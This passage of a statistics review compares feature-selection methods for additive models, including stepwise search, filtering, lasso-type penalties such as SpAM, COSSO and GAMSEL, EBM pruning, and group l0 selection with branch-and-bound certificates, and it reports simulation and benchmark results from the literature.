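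These results concern linear regression. Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues (2016), in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity*, extend them to a broad class of other objective functions. *Sparse Optimization on General Atomic Sets* (2019) shows that many forward-backward methods have guarantees no worse than those of forward selection alone, although this does not mean that backward steps always improve the result. All of these guarantees concern fit to the data used for selection, not test error.

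Finding the right features requires stronger conditions. The standard guarantee for forward selection requires that the absolute correlations of any feature with any k others sum to less than 1/2. When k is 8, their average must be below about 0.06. In the example, x3 has a correlation of 0.63 with both x1 and x2, for a sum of 1.26. Ament and Gomes point out that when the condition fails, forward selection isn't guaranteed to find the right features, no matter how little noise there is.

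For backward elimination, they prove that the search always recovers the true features of a linear model if

‖noise‖ < ½ · σ_min · (smallest true coefficient, ignoring its sign)

Here ‖noise‖ is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all cases, and σ_min is the smallest singular value of the feature table. σ_min is zero when some feature is an exact combination of others, and close to zero when one nearly is. The guarantee can therefore hold when features are correlated, but the more closely they overlap, the smaller the noise must be. In their experiments with highly correlated features, forward selection often chose the wrong ones even though its R² declined only gradually. Someone who wants to read the curves, not just use the predictions, may therefore have more reason to prefer backward elimination when there are enough cases for it.

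Zhang's theorem for FoBa covers problems with more features than cases, provided that no small set of features is close to redundant and no true coefficient is close to the noise level. Its constants make these conditions strict. Even with 1,000 cases and 40 uncorrelated features, all scaled to a mean square of 1, the theorem guarantees a 70% chance of success only if every true coefficient is at least slightly larger than the standard deviation of the noise. FoBa usually needs much less in practice, so the theorem is more useful for showing which conditions matter than for planning a study.

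### Stepwise and reluctant additive models

In an additive model, the search can also decide how flexible each curve should be. The function step.gam, in the R package gam, does this by giving each feature an ordered list of options, such as absent, straight line and smooth curve. Chouldechova and Hastie (2015) describe the procedure in *Generalized Additive Model Selection*. Starting from the empty model, each step tries moving each feature to its next option, one at a time, and keeps the single best change according to AIC. A curve takes two steps, so selecting eight curves from 40 features can take 16 steps and up to 640 fits. The search may never try a curve for a feature with a U-shaped effect and no overall slope, because the straight line that comes first doesn't improve the fit.

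Chouldechova and Hastie compared step.gam with their own method, GAMSEL, which uses shrinkage penalties of the kind covered in the next section. The two methods differed mainly in speed. For models of equal size, they distinguished useful features from useless ones about equally well. On a spam dataset with 57 features, the test error was 5.3% for step.gam and 5.5% for GAMSEL.

Reluctant additive modelling makes the preference for straight lines explicit. Tay and Tibshirani (2019), in *Reluctant generalized additive modeling*, proceed in three stages:

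1. Fit a sparse linear model with the lasso, a penalty on the absolute size of each coefficient that sets some of them to zero, and compute the residuals.
2. For each feature, fit a smooth curve to those residuals. Scale the curve down so that its spread is, by default, 0.6 times the average spread of the original features.
3. Run the lasso again with the original features and the scaled curves as candidates.

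The scaling makes the method reluctant because a curve at 0.6 of the usual spread needs a coefficient 1.67 times as large to have the same effect, and the lasso penalizes the size of the coefficient. The method is also less flexible than forward selection with refitting, because the last stage can stretch or shrink a curve but cannot change its shape.

A faster variant fits curves only for the features selected in the first stage. In a simulation where every relevant feature had both a straight-line and a curved effect, this variant had the lowest test error. In another, where the relevant effects had no straight-line component, neither this variant nor GAMSEL did better than predicting the average. Only the full version, which tries a curve for every feature, did.

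| Source and date | Data | Greedy or staged method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and Hastie, 2015 | 200 cases, 30 features | step.gam, 30 steps: 41.7 s | GAMSEL: 1.24 s |
| Chouldechova and Hastie, 2015 | 600 cases, 90 features | step.gam, 30 steps: 606 s | GAMSEL: 9.1 s |
| Hastie and colleagues, 2017 | 500 cases, 100 features, linear models | Forward selection: 0.8 s | Best subset: about 120 min |
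| Tay and Tibshirani, 2019 | 102 cases, 6,033 features | Reluctant: 32 s; faster variant: 3.5 s | GAMSEL: 72 s |

Computers and software have improved since these measurements, so the ratios within each row are more informative than the times in seconds. step.gam is slow because it refits a full additive model for every candidate move. Forward selection for linear models updates earlier calculations instead, and it went through 50 model sizes in less than a second.

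In Liu and Chen's simulations, forward selection of curves found the right features more often than SpAM, which selects curves with a shrinkage penalty. They used 400 cases and 20 features, four of which mattered, and counted how often each method found all four. For an additive outcome and uncorrelated features, forward selection succeeded in 99.8% of trials and SpAM in 84.2%. At a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of features, the figures were 81.9% and 11.8%, and at 0.8 they were 26.0% and 0.8%. Both methods were given the number of features that mattered, which an analyst with real data would not know.

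### Best-first boosting

Boosting can also be greedy. Chang and colleagues built a best-first variant of the EBM, called EBM-BF, that fits a candidate tree for every feature at each step and adds only the tree that reduces the error most.

Because the steps are as small as in an ordinary EBM, an early choice constrains the model less than it does in forward selection. Suppose that in the three-feature example each step were a tiny straight line instead of a tree. The first steps would all go to x3, but once its coefficient reached about 0.46, x1 and x2 would get steps too. Forward selection immediately gives x3 a coefficient of 0.80. However, boosting soon has all three features in the model and has no step that removes one.

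In EBM-BF, a feature that overlaps with stronger ones may get a nearly flat curve or none at all. This made predictions worse for some small population groups, as a later section describes. The method does not fix the number of features, so an analyst who needs exactly eight curves would have to add a rule, such as adding no new features after the eighth.

### Filtering before the fit

Filtering is the cheapest approach. It gives every feature a score, keeps the highest and only then fits a model, so 40 features require 40 scores and one fit. A common score is correlation with the outcome, but this misses some curves. If x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y = x², the correlation is zero even though x determines y completely. Mutual information avoids this problem:

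I(x; y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over all combinations of values, and p gives their probabilities. The score is zero only when x and y are independent. Here it is 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty about y. For continuous features, an analyst has to estimate the probabilities from data, for instance by binning.

Neither score depends on the other features. In the three-feature example with normally distributed values, mutual information ranks x3 first, just as R² does, so a filter that keeps two features selects x3 and either x1 or x2. For y = x1 − x2 with highly correlated features, both scores are low and a filter may discard the pair. If a feature scores well, so do its copies, and a filter may keep them all. Das and Kempe's guarantee for filtering by correlation is inversely proportional to the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of any k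 features. For eight near-copies that eigenvalue is close to 8, so the guarantee is at most about an eighth of the best R².

Some filters measure redundancy instead. The variance inflation factor of a feature is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² here measures how well the other features predict that feature. It is 5 for x3 and 3 for x1 and x2, so removing the feature with the highest factor leaves the right pair. But the calculation doesn't use y, so it would remove x3 even if x3 were the only feature that mattered.

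In *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, Charran R and Das Mahapatra (2023) tested several filters before fitting an EBM to credit data with 305 features. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the model finds.

| Selection before the EBM | Features kept | F1 score |
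|---|---|---|
| None | 305 | 97.79 |
| Variance threshold | 187 | 98.26 |
| Correlation | 73 | 97.68 |
| Variance inflation factor | 45 | 96.92 |
| Permutation importance | 25 | 97.90 |

Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows after one feature's values are shuffled. Because it needs a fitted model, it is not strictly a filter. It kept about a third as many features as the correlation filter and scored slightly higher. The differences are hard to interpret, however. The positive class appears to be the large majority, in which case labelling every case positive would give an F1 score of about 95. The study also reports only one figure for each method, with no measure of how much it would vary on another split of the data. Filtering did not reliably save time either, since the final EBM took 21 seconds with all 305 features and 26 seconds with the 73 that the correlation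 filter kept.

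## Penalties that shrink whole curves to zero

A greedy search considers one feature at a time and either includes it or leaves it out. Shrinkage penalties gradually pull all the curves toward zero as they are fitted together, and the right kind of penalty makes some curves exactly zero. The oldest of these penalties is the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced for linear models in 1996.

### From the lasso to the group lasso

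The ridge penalty described earlier shrank a coefficient of 0.8 to 0.008 without ever removing it. The lasso replaces the square of the coefficient with its absolute value. For a single coefficient that the data alone would set to z, the fit minimizes

½(z − β)² + λg|β|

The solution β is z moved toward zero by λg, or exactly zero if λg is at least as large as |z|. For example, if z = 0.8, then λg = 0.3 gives β = 0.5, and any λg of 0.8 or more gives zero. Unlike with a ridge penalty, moving β toward zero by a given amount lowers the penalty by the same amount, however close β is to zero.

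The lasso, applied directly to an additive model, removes individual coefficients rather than whole features. In the hospital model, blood pressure has the coefficients +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2. If the coefficients don't affect one another, a lasso penalty of 0.1 changes them to +0.2, 0 and +0.1, so blood pressure stays in the model.

The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin proposed in 2006, penalizes the length of the whole list:

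Loss + λg Σ √d_j · ‖β_j‖, where ‖β_j‖ = √(β_j1² + β_j2² + …)

Here d_j is the number of coefficients in group j, and √d_j compensates for differences in group size. The blood pressure group has length √0.14 = 0.37. If we leave out the √d_j factor, a penalty of 0.1 shortens the group to 0.27 by multiplying all three coefficients by 0.73, which gives +0.22, −0.07 and +0.15. A penalty of 0.37 or more sets all three to zero at once. The square root in the length is essential, because without it the formula would be a ridge penalty again.

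### Sparse additive models

Ravikumar, Lafferty and colleagues (2007), in *Sparse Additive Models*, carried this idea over from coefficients to curves. Their method, SpAM, measures a curve by its typical height, the square root of its mean squared value over the training cases. This section calls that number the curve's size. SpAM starts with every curve at zero and updates one feature at a time:

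1. Compute the residual left by all the other curves.
2. Smooth this residual against the feature to get a provisional curve.
3. Compute the size s of the provisional curve.
4. Multiply the curve by 1 − λg/s, which reduces its size by exactly λg. If s is no larger than λg, set the curve to zero.
5. Shift the curve so that it averages zero.

The algorithm cycles through the features until the curves stop changing. With λg = 0.2, a provisional curve of size 1.0 shrinks to 0.8, one of size 0.25 shrinks to 0.05, and one of size 0.15 shrinks to zero. A curve that has shrunk to zero can become nonzero in a later cycle, because the residual changes whenever another curve does.

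Any smoother can do step 2. If it is a least-squares fit to a fixed set of basis functions, the updates minimize

½ · mean squared error + λg Σ size(f_j)

This objective is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, as a greedy search can. The analyst starts with a λg large enough to remove every curve and lowers it in small steps, using each solution as the starting point for the next. This produces a path of models from empty to dense.

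Finding the exact minimum doesn't guarantee finding the right features. In the earlier example, y = x1 + x2 and x3 is a noisy measurement of their total. With all three features scaled to variance 1, the lasso, like forward selection, selects x3 first. x1 and x2 enter when λg falls below 0.54. From then on the coefficient of x3 shrinks, but it reaches zero only when λg does. At λg = 0.1, x1 and x2 have coefficients of 0.82 and x3 still has 0.13. x3 stays in the model because a small coefficient on it can replace small coefficients on both x1 and x2, which adds less to the penalty. Ravikumar and colleagues prove that SpAM finds the right features as the data grow, but their proof assumes that the relevant features can't predict an irrelevant one too well, and x3 violates that assumption.

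### Why smoothing alone removes nothing

The smoothness penalty described earlier can turn a curve into a straight line but can't remove it. The reason is visible when Chouldechova and Hastie write a smoothing spline as a sum of basis curves u_k, ordered from simple to wiggly:

f(x) = Σ_k u_k(x) · z_k / (1 + λs d_k)

Without the penalty, each basis curve would have the coefficient z_k, and d_k measures how much the curve bends. A straight line has a d_k of zero, so its coefficient never shrinks. For curves that bend, the coefficients shrink but, as in ridge regression, never reach zero.

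A penalty that removes features must therefore apply to straight lines as well as bends and grow in proportion to the curve's size rather than the square of its size. Three designs meet both conditions while still controlling smoothness.

Lin and Zhang (2006), in *Component selection and smoothing in multivariate nonparametric regression*, introduced COSSO, which came before SpAM. With each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it penalizes

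√( [f(1) − f(0)]² + ∫ f″(x)² dx )

The first part penalizes the curve's overall rise, and the second penalizes its bending. Traditional smoothing splines add up squared norms of this kind, while COSSO adds up the norms themselves. Lin and Zhang compare this change to replacing ridge regression with the lasso. One setting controls both selection and smoothness, which makes tuning simple but means the two can't be adjusted separately.

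Meier, van de Geer and Bühlmann (2009), in *High-dimensional additive modeling*, separate them:

λg √( size(f)² + λs ∫ f″(x)² dx )

For any fixed λs, a change of coordinates turns this problem into an ordinary group lasso, so existing software can solve it. When Meier and colleagues set λs to zero in a simulation, the curves were too wiggly. They also considered adding the size and the roughness as separate norms, which has good theoretical properties but takes more computation. *Penalized Estimation in Additive Regression with High-Dimensional Data* (2017) analyses a penalty of that form, in which one norm mainly produces sparsity and the other smoothness.

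GAMSEL, the method that Chouldechova and Hastie compared with step.gam, gives every feature a slope α_j and a separate group of curve coefficients β_j. Its selection penalty is

λg Σ ( γ|α_j| + (1 − γ)‖β_j‖ )

where the length ‖β_j‖ counts wigglier basis curves more heavily. If both parts are zero, the feature is out. If only α_j survives, the feature has a straight line, and if β_j survives, it has a curve. As λg falls, a feature typically goes from nothing to a line to a curve. Lowering γ below one half makes lines cheaper relative to curves. A further smoothness penalty limits how much the curves can bend at the end of the path.

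| Method | What it charges for | What can happen to a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing spline | Squared bending | Becomes a straight line, never removed |
| SpAM | Size | Removed or kept; the smoother sets the bending |
| COSSO | Rise and bending, under one square root | Removed or kept; one setting for both |
| Meier and colleagues | Size and bending, under one square root | Removed or kept; separate settings |
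| GAMSEL | Slope, plus size of the curved part | Removed, made a line or made a curve |

The option of a straight line helps when some of the true effects are straight. Chouldechova and Hastie simulated 200 cases with 30 features, of which ten mattered. At equal model sizes, GAMSEL selected fewer irrelevant features than SpAM when six or all ten of the true effects were lines. When all ten were curves and there was little noise, SpAM did slightly better. In their similar simulation with six lines and four curves, mgcv's selection option kept 23 to 25 features on average, depending on the setting, while GAMSEL kept 17. Both found nearly all of the ten that mattered.

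### Flattened curves and leftover features

Seventeen curves is still a lot when ten would do, even though Chouldechova and Hastie used a tuning rule that favours small models. The rule picks the strongest penalty whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest. The excess arises because λg not only determines which curves are removed but also shrinks the ones that stay.

Suppose that four uncorrelated features matter and that chance gives each of 20 irrelevant ones a provisional curve of size 0.2. Setting λg = 0.2 removes the irrelevant curves but also shrinks each real curve by 0.2, which adds 4 × 0.2² = 0.16 to the mean squared error. At λg = 0.167, the real curves shrink less and the irrelevant ones keep a size of only 0.033, so the added error is 0.133. No other λg gives a lower error, so an analyst who chooses λg to minimize prediction error keeps 24 curves instead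 of four.

Meier and colleagues found much the same in simulations. With 150 cases and 200 features, four of them relevant, they chose both penalties by the error on a separate validation sample. The model included all four relevant features in all 100 runs, plus an average of 24 irrelevant ones. With 100 cases and 1,000 correlated features, it included on average 3.5 of the four relevant features and 34 others. This fits their theory, which guarantees under certain conditions that the selected set includes every feature with a strong enough effect, but not that it excludes the rest.

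The problem can be mild with fewer candidate features and more data. Ravikumar and colleagues added 20 meaningless features to the ten in a 506-case dataset of Boston house prices, and SpAM removed all 20. It also removed four of the original features, a result they had not seen in other studies of the data. Lin and Zhang simulated 500 cases with 60 features, 12 of them relevant, and COSSO tuned by five-fold cross-validation kept 12.0 features on average. Tuning with a quicker formula that approximates cross-validation gave 18.0, so the tuning rule can matter as much as the penalty. COSSO's rescaling step, which shrinks large curves relatively little, may also have helped.

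Flattening also makes the models along a path hard to compare. Ravikumar and colleagues fitted SpAM to 300 emails described by 57 features and tested how well it recognized spam among 4,301 others. The error was 20.1% with two features and 17.3% with six. The best model, which they describe as having 33 features, reached 10.8%. With all the features, the error rose again to between 11.2% and 12.6%. They chose the penalty using the test emails, so 10.8% is somewhat optimistic. More importantly, the six-feature model had a strong penalty, which flattened its curves. Its 17.3% error combines the error from leaving out 51 features with the error from flattening the other six, and only a refit could separate the two.

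### Refitting and adaptive weights

Refitting uses the penalty only to choose the features. The analyst fits the selected curves again without λg, keeping only the smoothness penalty. In the example with 20 irrelevant features, λg = 0.2 followed by a refit gives four curves at full height. But if the analyst first tunes λg for prediction, gets 0.167 and then refits, the irrelevant curves grow back from 0.033 to 0.2 and add 20 × 0.2² = 0.8 to the error, six times the total before the refit. The analyst should therefore choose λg using the validation error of the refitted model.

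Refitting can't remove a feature that the penalty has kept. In the example with x3, a refit brings the coefficients of x1 and x2 back to about 1 and the coefficient of x3 close to zero, but not exactly to zero when the data are noisy. Ravikumar and colleagues suggest testing each surviving curve against zero, because they expect that choosing λg by estimated prediction error alone can overfit.

With adaptive weights, the analyst fits the model once, measures each curve, and fits again with a penalty on each feature inversely proportional to its curve's size in the first fit. If the real curves in the example start at size 1 and the irrelevant ones at 0.2, the irrelevant ones get five times the penalty. Setting λg = 0.04 is then enough to remove them all, and the real curves lose only 0.04 each, which reduces the error from flattening to 0.0064. Weights can also deal with x3, since a first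 fit without a penalty gives it a coefficient near zero and the second fit then penalizes it heavily.

When Meier and colleagues weighted both size and roughness in this way, the average number of irrelevant features selected in their 200-feature simulation dropped from 24 to 4, and the prediction error fell by about half. But the weighting can also lose relevant features when their effects are hard to detect. In a simulation with rapidly oscillating curves, the number of relevant features found fell from 2.8 to 2.3 out of four. The second fit heavily penalizes a feature that the first fit underestimates, and it can't restore one that the first fit removes. *Penalized Likelihood and Bayesian Function Selection in Regression Models* (2013) describes an adaptive version of COSSO that takes its weights from an ordinary smoothing spline, which removes no features, so all of them remain available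 to the second fit.

Meier and colleagues also used their original, unweighted penalty to look for short DNA patterns that attract a certain protein. They had binding measurements for 287 regions and scores for 196 candidate patterns. Cross-validation kept 28 curves, too many to follow up in the laboratory with much confidence. They then refitted the model to 100 random resamples and counted how often it kept each pattern. One of the two patterns kept most often was the known binding site. An experiment showed that the protein doesn't bind directly to the other, which may be the site of a partner protein.

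### Pruning a finished EBM

An analyst can also apply the lasso after fitting, to a model that has no selection step of its own. Dahlmann and colleagues do this with EBMs:

1. Fit a dense EBM.
2. For every case, record what each term contributes to the prediction. This gives a new table with one column per term.
3. Run the lasso on that table, allowing only multipliers of zero or more.
4. Multiply each curve by its multiplier and delete the terms whose multiplier is zero.

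Each column already stands for a whole curve, so the plain lasso is enough, with no need to define groups. The multipliers can't be negative, so the lasso can't turn a curve upside down. Keeping the columns on their original scale also builds in adaptive weights, because a term with a small spread needs a larger multiplier to make any difference and so incurs a larger penalty. COSSO's rescaling step is almost the same calculation, but COSSO smooths the curves again afterwards. Here the multipliers can make a curve taller or flatter but can't change its shape, which the EBM fitted alongside terms that the lasso has since removed.

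| Data | Terms before | Terms after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS progression, 1,822 patients | 379 | 19 | Mean squared error 0.265 | Slightly higher, no figure given |
| Caravan insurance, 9,822 customers | 95 | 12 | Deviance 0.414, AUC 0.756 | Deviance 0.420, AUC 0.728 |

The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen buyer above a randomly chosen non-buyer, so 0.5 is guessing. For the insurance data, a model with no terms has a deviance of 0.459, so the pruned model keeps about 86% of the full EBM's improvement with an eighth of the terms. The 800 customers ranked most likely to own a policy included 131 owners under the full model and 134 under the pruned one. A random 800 would include about 49. The pruned models' results are slightly optimistic because the same test data were used to choose the penalty. Dahlmann and colleagues also expect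 the pruned models to score new cases much faster, which is plausible because they have far fewer terms to look up, but the paper reports no timings.

The 19 ALS terms show both of the lasso's tendencies. The largest term contributes 0.053 to a typical prediction and the smallest 0.0003, so at least one curve adds a plot but barely affects predictions. Four terms involve different summaries of the change in one measure of lung capacity. The time since the disease began appears in all ten pair terms, but the lasso removed the separate curve for time. Dahlmann and colleagues suggest versions of the lasso that would keep related terms together, but did not test them.

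### Group lasso on random intervals

New methods still use the group lasso, including some that apply it to the weights of neural networks. *Sparse Additive Model Pruning for Order-Based Causal Structure Learning* (Kanamori, Suzuki and Takagi, 2026) uses it to find which variables in a dataset directly influence which others. A common approach to this problem first orders the variables so that causes come before effects, then decides which earlier variables to keep as direct causes of each one. The second step is feature selection, repeated for every variable. The standard method fits a spline model each time and runs a significance test on each curve, which is slow and, over so many tests, prone to error.

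Their replacement, SARTRE, fits a step function to each feature. It grows five small decision trees per feature with randomly placed splits, and each tree divides the feature's range into at most eight intervals. This gives up to 40 overlapping intervals, each with an indicator and a coefficient. The group lasso then fits all the coefficients, with one group per feature, and a feature whose coefficients are all zero is not a direct cause. Because the splits don't depend on the outcome, SARTRE can generate the intervals once and reuse them for every variable.

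Kanamori and colleagues compared SARTRE with SCORE, which uses the standard spline tests, and with DAS, which screens out unlikely causes before testing. All three used the same ordering method. The error below is roughly the number of missing, extra or reversed arrows in the resulting causal diagram, averaged over ten resamples of 2,000 cases.

| Method | Protein signalling: errors | Time | Brain imaging: errors | Time |
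|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE | 43.2 | 14.7 s | 19.6 | 11.4 s |
| DAS | 27.6 | 6.4 s | 11.6 | 4.8 s |
| SARTRE | 22.7 | 3.6 s | 12.9 | 3.2 s |

SARTRE was the fastest on both datasets and the most accurate on one. In simulations it did best when each variable had few direct causes. With many causes per variable and plenty of data, the spline tests were more accurate. Kanamori and colleagues set the penalty λg to 0.1 throughout because it gave the best diagrams in most of their simulations, but stronger penalties often produced a higher share of correct arrows. They have no automatic way to set the penalty for a new dataset, and no proof that the method removes the right features.

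They also evaluated only which features were selected, not the curves themselves. SARTRE has no smoothness penalty, and five trees with seven splits each allow a curve to change height in 35 places. Someone who wanted to interpret the curves would do better to use SARTRE only to select features, then refit those features with a smoother.

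## Group ℓ0: counting features directly

Unlike the group lasso, which also flattens the curves it keeps, a group ℓ0 penalty only removes curves. It adds λ0 to the objective for every curve in the model, however tall the curve is. The name comes from the ℓ0 "norm" of a list, which is the number of nonzero entries, where the entries here are groups.

### Separate settings for smoothness and number

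Hazimeh and colleagues fit a sparse additive model by minimizing

Σ_i ( y_i − Σ_j f_j(x_ij) )² + λs Σ_j ∫ f_j″(x)² dx + λ0 · (number of curves that are not zero)

The first term is the squared error. λs controls how much the curves bend, and λ0 controls how many there are. The penalty of Meier and colleagues couples smoothing with shrinking, but the ℓ0 objective does not shrink straight lines, since neither of its penalties depends on a line's slope. λs and λ0 still interact, since a high λs can keep a feature with a sharply curved effect from reducing the error by as much as λ0.

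λ0 is in the same units as the squared error. With 400 cases and an outcome scaled to variance 1, the squared error before fitting is 400. Setting λ0 = 4 then means that each curve has to remove at least another 1% of that total, beyond what the other curves can do without it. The same kind of penalty can apply to pairs of features, which a later section covers.

### Keeping or dropping a whole group

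The algorithms update one group of coefficients at a time. They first take a gradient step, which gives a provisional group z:

z = current coefficients − (gradient of the loss) / L

L is a number at least as large as the curvature of the loss in any direction within the group. The new coefficients β then minimize

(L/2) ‖β − z‖² + λg ‖β‖ + λ0 · 1[β ≠ 0]

The λg term is an optional group lasso penalty. Because L is at least as large as the curvature, this expression is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the true objective and equals it at the current coefficients. Any β that lowers the expression therefore lowers the true objective too.

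Setting β to zero gives a value of (L/2)‖z‖². If β is not zero, the best choice is the one from the group lasso, which is z shortened by λg/L. Call the remaining length r = ‖z‖ − λg/L. Substituting it into the expression gives (L/2)‖z‖² − (L/2)r² + λ0. Keeping the group is better only if (L/2)r² is more than λ0, so the rule is to keep it when

‖z‖ > √(2λ0/L) + λg/L

and then to shorten it by λg/L. Thompson and Vahid (2021), in *Group selection and shrinkage*, arrived at the same rule independently.

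With L = 4, λ0 = 2 and λg = 0, the cut-off is √(4/4) = 1. The group z = (0.96, 0.72) has length 1.2, so both of its coefficients keep their values. Deleting it would add 2 × 1.2² = 2.88 to the loss and reduce the penalty by only 2. A group lasso with the same cut-off has λg = 4 and shrinks the group's length from 1.2 to 0.2, giving (0.16, 0.12).

| Length of z | Group ℓ0 (λ0 = 2) | Group lasso (λg = 4) | Both (λ0 = 2, λg = 0.4) |
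|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Under the ℓ0 rule, every group that is kept has a length of at least √(2λ0/L), which rules out terms as small as the smallest one in the pruned ALS model. But a slight change in the data can change the fitted curve abruptly. If the threshold is 1 and a group's length before thresholding moves from 0.99 to 1.01, the ℓ0 rule changes its final length from 0 to 1.01, whereas the group lasso would change it from 0 to 0.01.

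### Cyclic descent and swaps

Cyclic descent applies this update to each group in turn until the coefficients settle. Hazimeh and colleagues prove that every change in the support lowers the objective by at least a fixed amount, so the support can change only a finite number of times. Once the support stops changing, the coefficients converge to the best fit for it. The proof requires either a small ridge penalty or a condition that rules out exact redundancy within small sets of features.

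The guarantee is that no further update of a single group would improve the model. Another subset may still be much better, and the result can depend on the starting point and on the order of the features. Swap search therefore looks further:

1. Run cyclic descent until it stops.
2. Remove up to m selected curves, add up to m others, and fit only the new ones while holding the rest fixed.
3. If an exchange lowers the objective, return to step 1 with the new model. If none does, stop.

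No exchange of this size can improve the final model. Larger values of m give a stronger guarantee but take much longer. With eight curves selected from 40 features, there are 256 ways to exchange one for one and 13,888 ways to exchange two for two. In the earlier example where x3 stands in for x1 + x2, descent can stop at x3 alone for some values of λ0. Only a search that can add two features at once then finds the perfect pair, x1 and x2.

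Hazimeh and colleagues used m = 1 in their main experiments. They simulated 1,250 groups of four features, of which 25 groups mattered, with strong correlation between neighbouring groups. Swap search found exactly the right groups once there were about 2,000 cases, but the group lasso still had not done so with 5,000. On average across the sample sizes, cyclic descent took 11 seconds, swap search 42 and the group lasso 4, although the group lasso software was written in a faster language.

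Their software handles only squared error. The R package grpsel, by Thompson and Vahid, combines descent and swaps in the same way but also fits yes-or-no outcomes. It lets groups overlap, so a feature can enter the model as a straight line or as a curve, as in GAMSEL.

### Proving that no subset is better

Neither descent nor swap search shows how far its answer is from the best one. For that, Hazimeh and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each curve gets a switch w_j that is either 0 or 1:

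minimize Loss + λ0 Σ w_j subject to ‖β_j‖ ≤ M · w_j

When the switch is 0, the whole group must be zero. When it is 1, the group can have any length up to M, a limit that has to be large enough not to exclude the best solution. Branch and bound then searches the subsets without fitting them all:

1. Let every switch take any value between 0 and 1 and solve this easier problem. Its minimum is a lower bound on the objective of every real model.
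2. Choose a switch with a fractional value and create two subproblems, one with the switch at 0 and the other with it at 1.
3. Solve the easier version of each subproblem. If its lower bound is above the objective of the best real model so far, discard the subproblem and every subset it contains.
4. Repeat until the lowest remaining bound is close enough to the best real model.

Suppose swap search has found a model with an objective of 72, and the lower bound for all models without age is 75. With 40 features, that one comparison eliminates about 550 billion subsets. A good starting model therefore saves a lot of time.

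The easier problem is close to a group lasso. A curve of length ‖β_j‖ needs a switch value of only ‖β_j‖/M, so the counting penalty becomes (λ0/M)‖β_j‖, which is a group lasso penalty with λg = λ0/M. A curve of length 1 therefore adds λ0/5 when M is 5 but only λ0/10 when M is 10. A larger M gives lower bounds, so the search can discard fewer subsets.

A ridge penalty helps here because the program can divide each curve's ridge term by its switch. This changes nothing when the switch is 1, but at 0.2 it makes the ridge term five times as large. The larger term raises the lower bounds, which shortens the search.

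Hazimeh and colleagues timed their solver on simulated data with 1,000 cases, groups of ten coefficients and five groups that mattered. They stopped it when the gap between the best model's objective and the lower bound fell to 1% of that objective, or after 24 hours.

| Coefficients | Groups | With ridge | Without ridge | Without ridge, M doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 96 s | 373 s | 1,010 s |
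| 10,000 | 1,000 | 199 s | 466 s | Unfinished, gap 3.9% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 231 s | 1,136 s | Unfinished, gap 20.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 386 s | 1,628 s | Unfinished, gap 21.6% |
| 5,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,922 s | 11,627 s | Not reported |

The commercial solver Gurobi needed 24,223 seconds with the ridge penalty and 8,737 without it for the smallest problem, and it could not finish any of the others. These times make the task look easier than it is. The researchers set the limit M from a fit to the groups that truly mattered, which nobody knows with real data, and features in different groups had correlations of only about 0.1. The last column gives an idea of how much a looser guess for M slows the search. The slowdown is less serious with a ridge penalty, where removing M altogether made their solver take between 1.7 and 3.2 times as long. With 10,000 coefficients and a ridge penalty,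 increasing the number of cases from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the time from 199 seconds to 5,796.

Newer solvers use graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs* (2025) notes that most work in this area looks for good models and little of it certifies that they are optimal. Its method computes the first lower bound faster for generalized linear models, a class that includes logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods* (2026) extends the approach to every subproblem in the search. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) processes many subproblems together and can compute a valid lower bound before fully solving a subproblem, which lets it discard bad subsets early.

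Lucas, Meng and Mazumder (2026) report in *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* that, for linear regression with a ridge penalty, their GPU solver was faster than the same method on a CPU, an earlier specialized solver and commercial software. All four solvers count individual coefficients, so if applied to an additive model with several coefficients per curve, they would certify the number of coefficients, not the number of features.

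### What an optimality certificate leaves open

A certificate means that, for this sample and these values of λ0 and λs, no other subset has a training objective lower by more than the stated gap. The selected features may still not be the ones that affect the outcome.

Suppose two laboratory tests measure nearly the same thing, and the best models using one or the other have objectives of 60.0 and 60.2. A solver run to a full certificate correctly returns the model at 60.0, but another sample of patients could easily reverse the order. A solver that stops at a gap of 1% may return either model. The certificate also can't account for a cause nobody recorded, or show that λ0 was a sensible choice.

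An analyst can check whether a feature is necessary by looking at other good models. Zhong and colleagues approximate the Rashomon set, which is the set of all sparse additive models whose loss is below a chosen limit. For each feature, they compute the smallest and largest importance across these models, where importance is the average absolute height of the feature's curve. If the smallest value is well above zero, every model in the set relies on the feature, and if it is zero, at least one model does without it. However, the search starts from the bins of one fitted model, so it excludes any features that model left out.

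### False groups and noise features

The largest differences between ℓ0 selection and the group lasso appear in simulations with far more features than cases. Hazimeh and colleagues generated 1,000 cases with 100,000 features and repeated each experiment 500 times. In the first setting, the features formed 10,000 groups of ten, every pair of groups had a correlation of 0.9, and ten groups mattered. In the second, there were 25,000 groups of four, the correlation was 0.3, and 20 groups mattered. The group MCP and group SCAD penalties start out like the group lasso but stop growing once a group's coefficients are large, so they shrink large coefficients less.

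| Method | Correlation 0.9: true groups found, of 10 | False groups | Error | Correlation 0.3: true groups found, of 20 | False groups | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ℓ0 with swaps | 8.9 | 1.1 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 0.2 | 1.12 |
| Group lasso | 9.6 | 199.0 | 26.9 | 19.8 | 261.8 | 5.06 |
| Group MCP | 9.4 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 15.1 | 1.20 |
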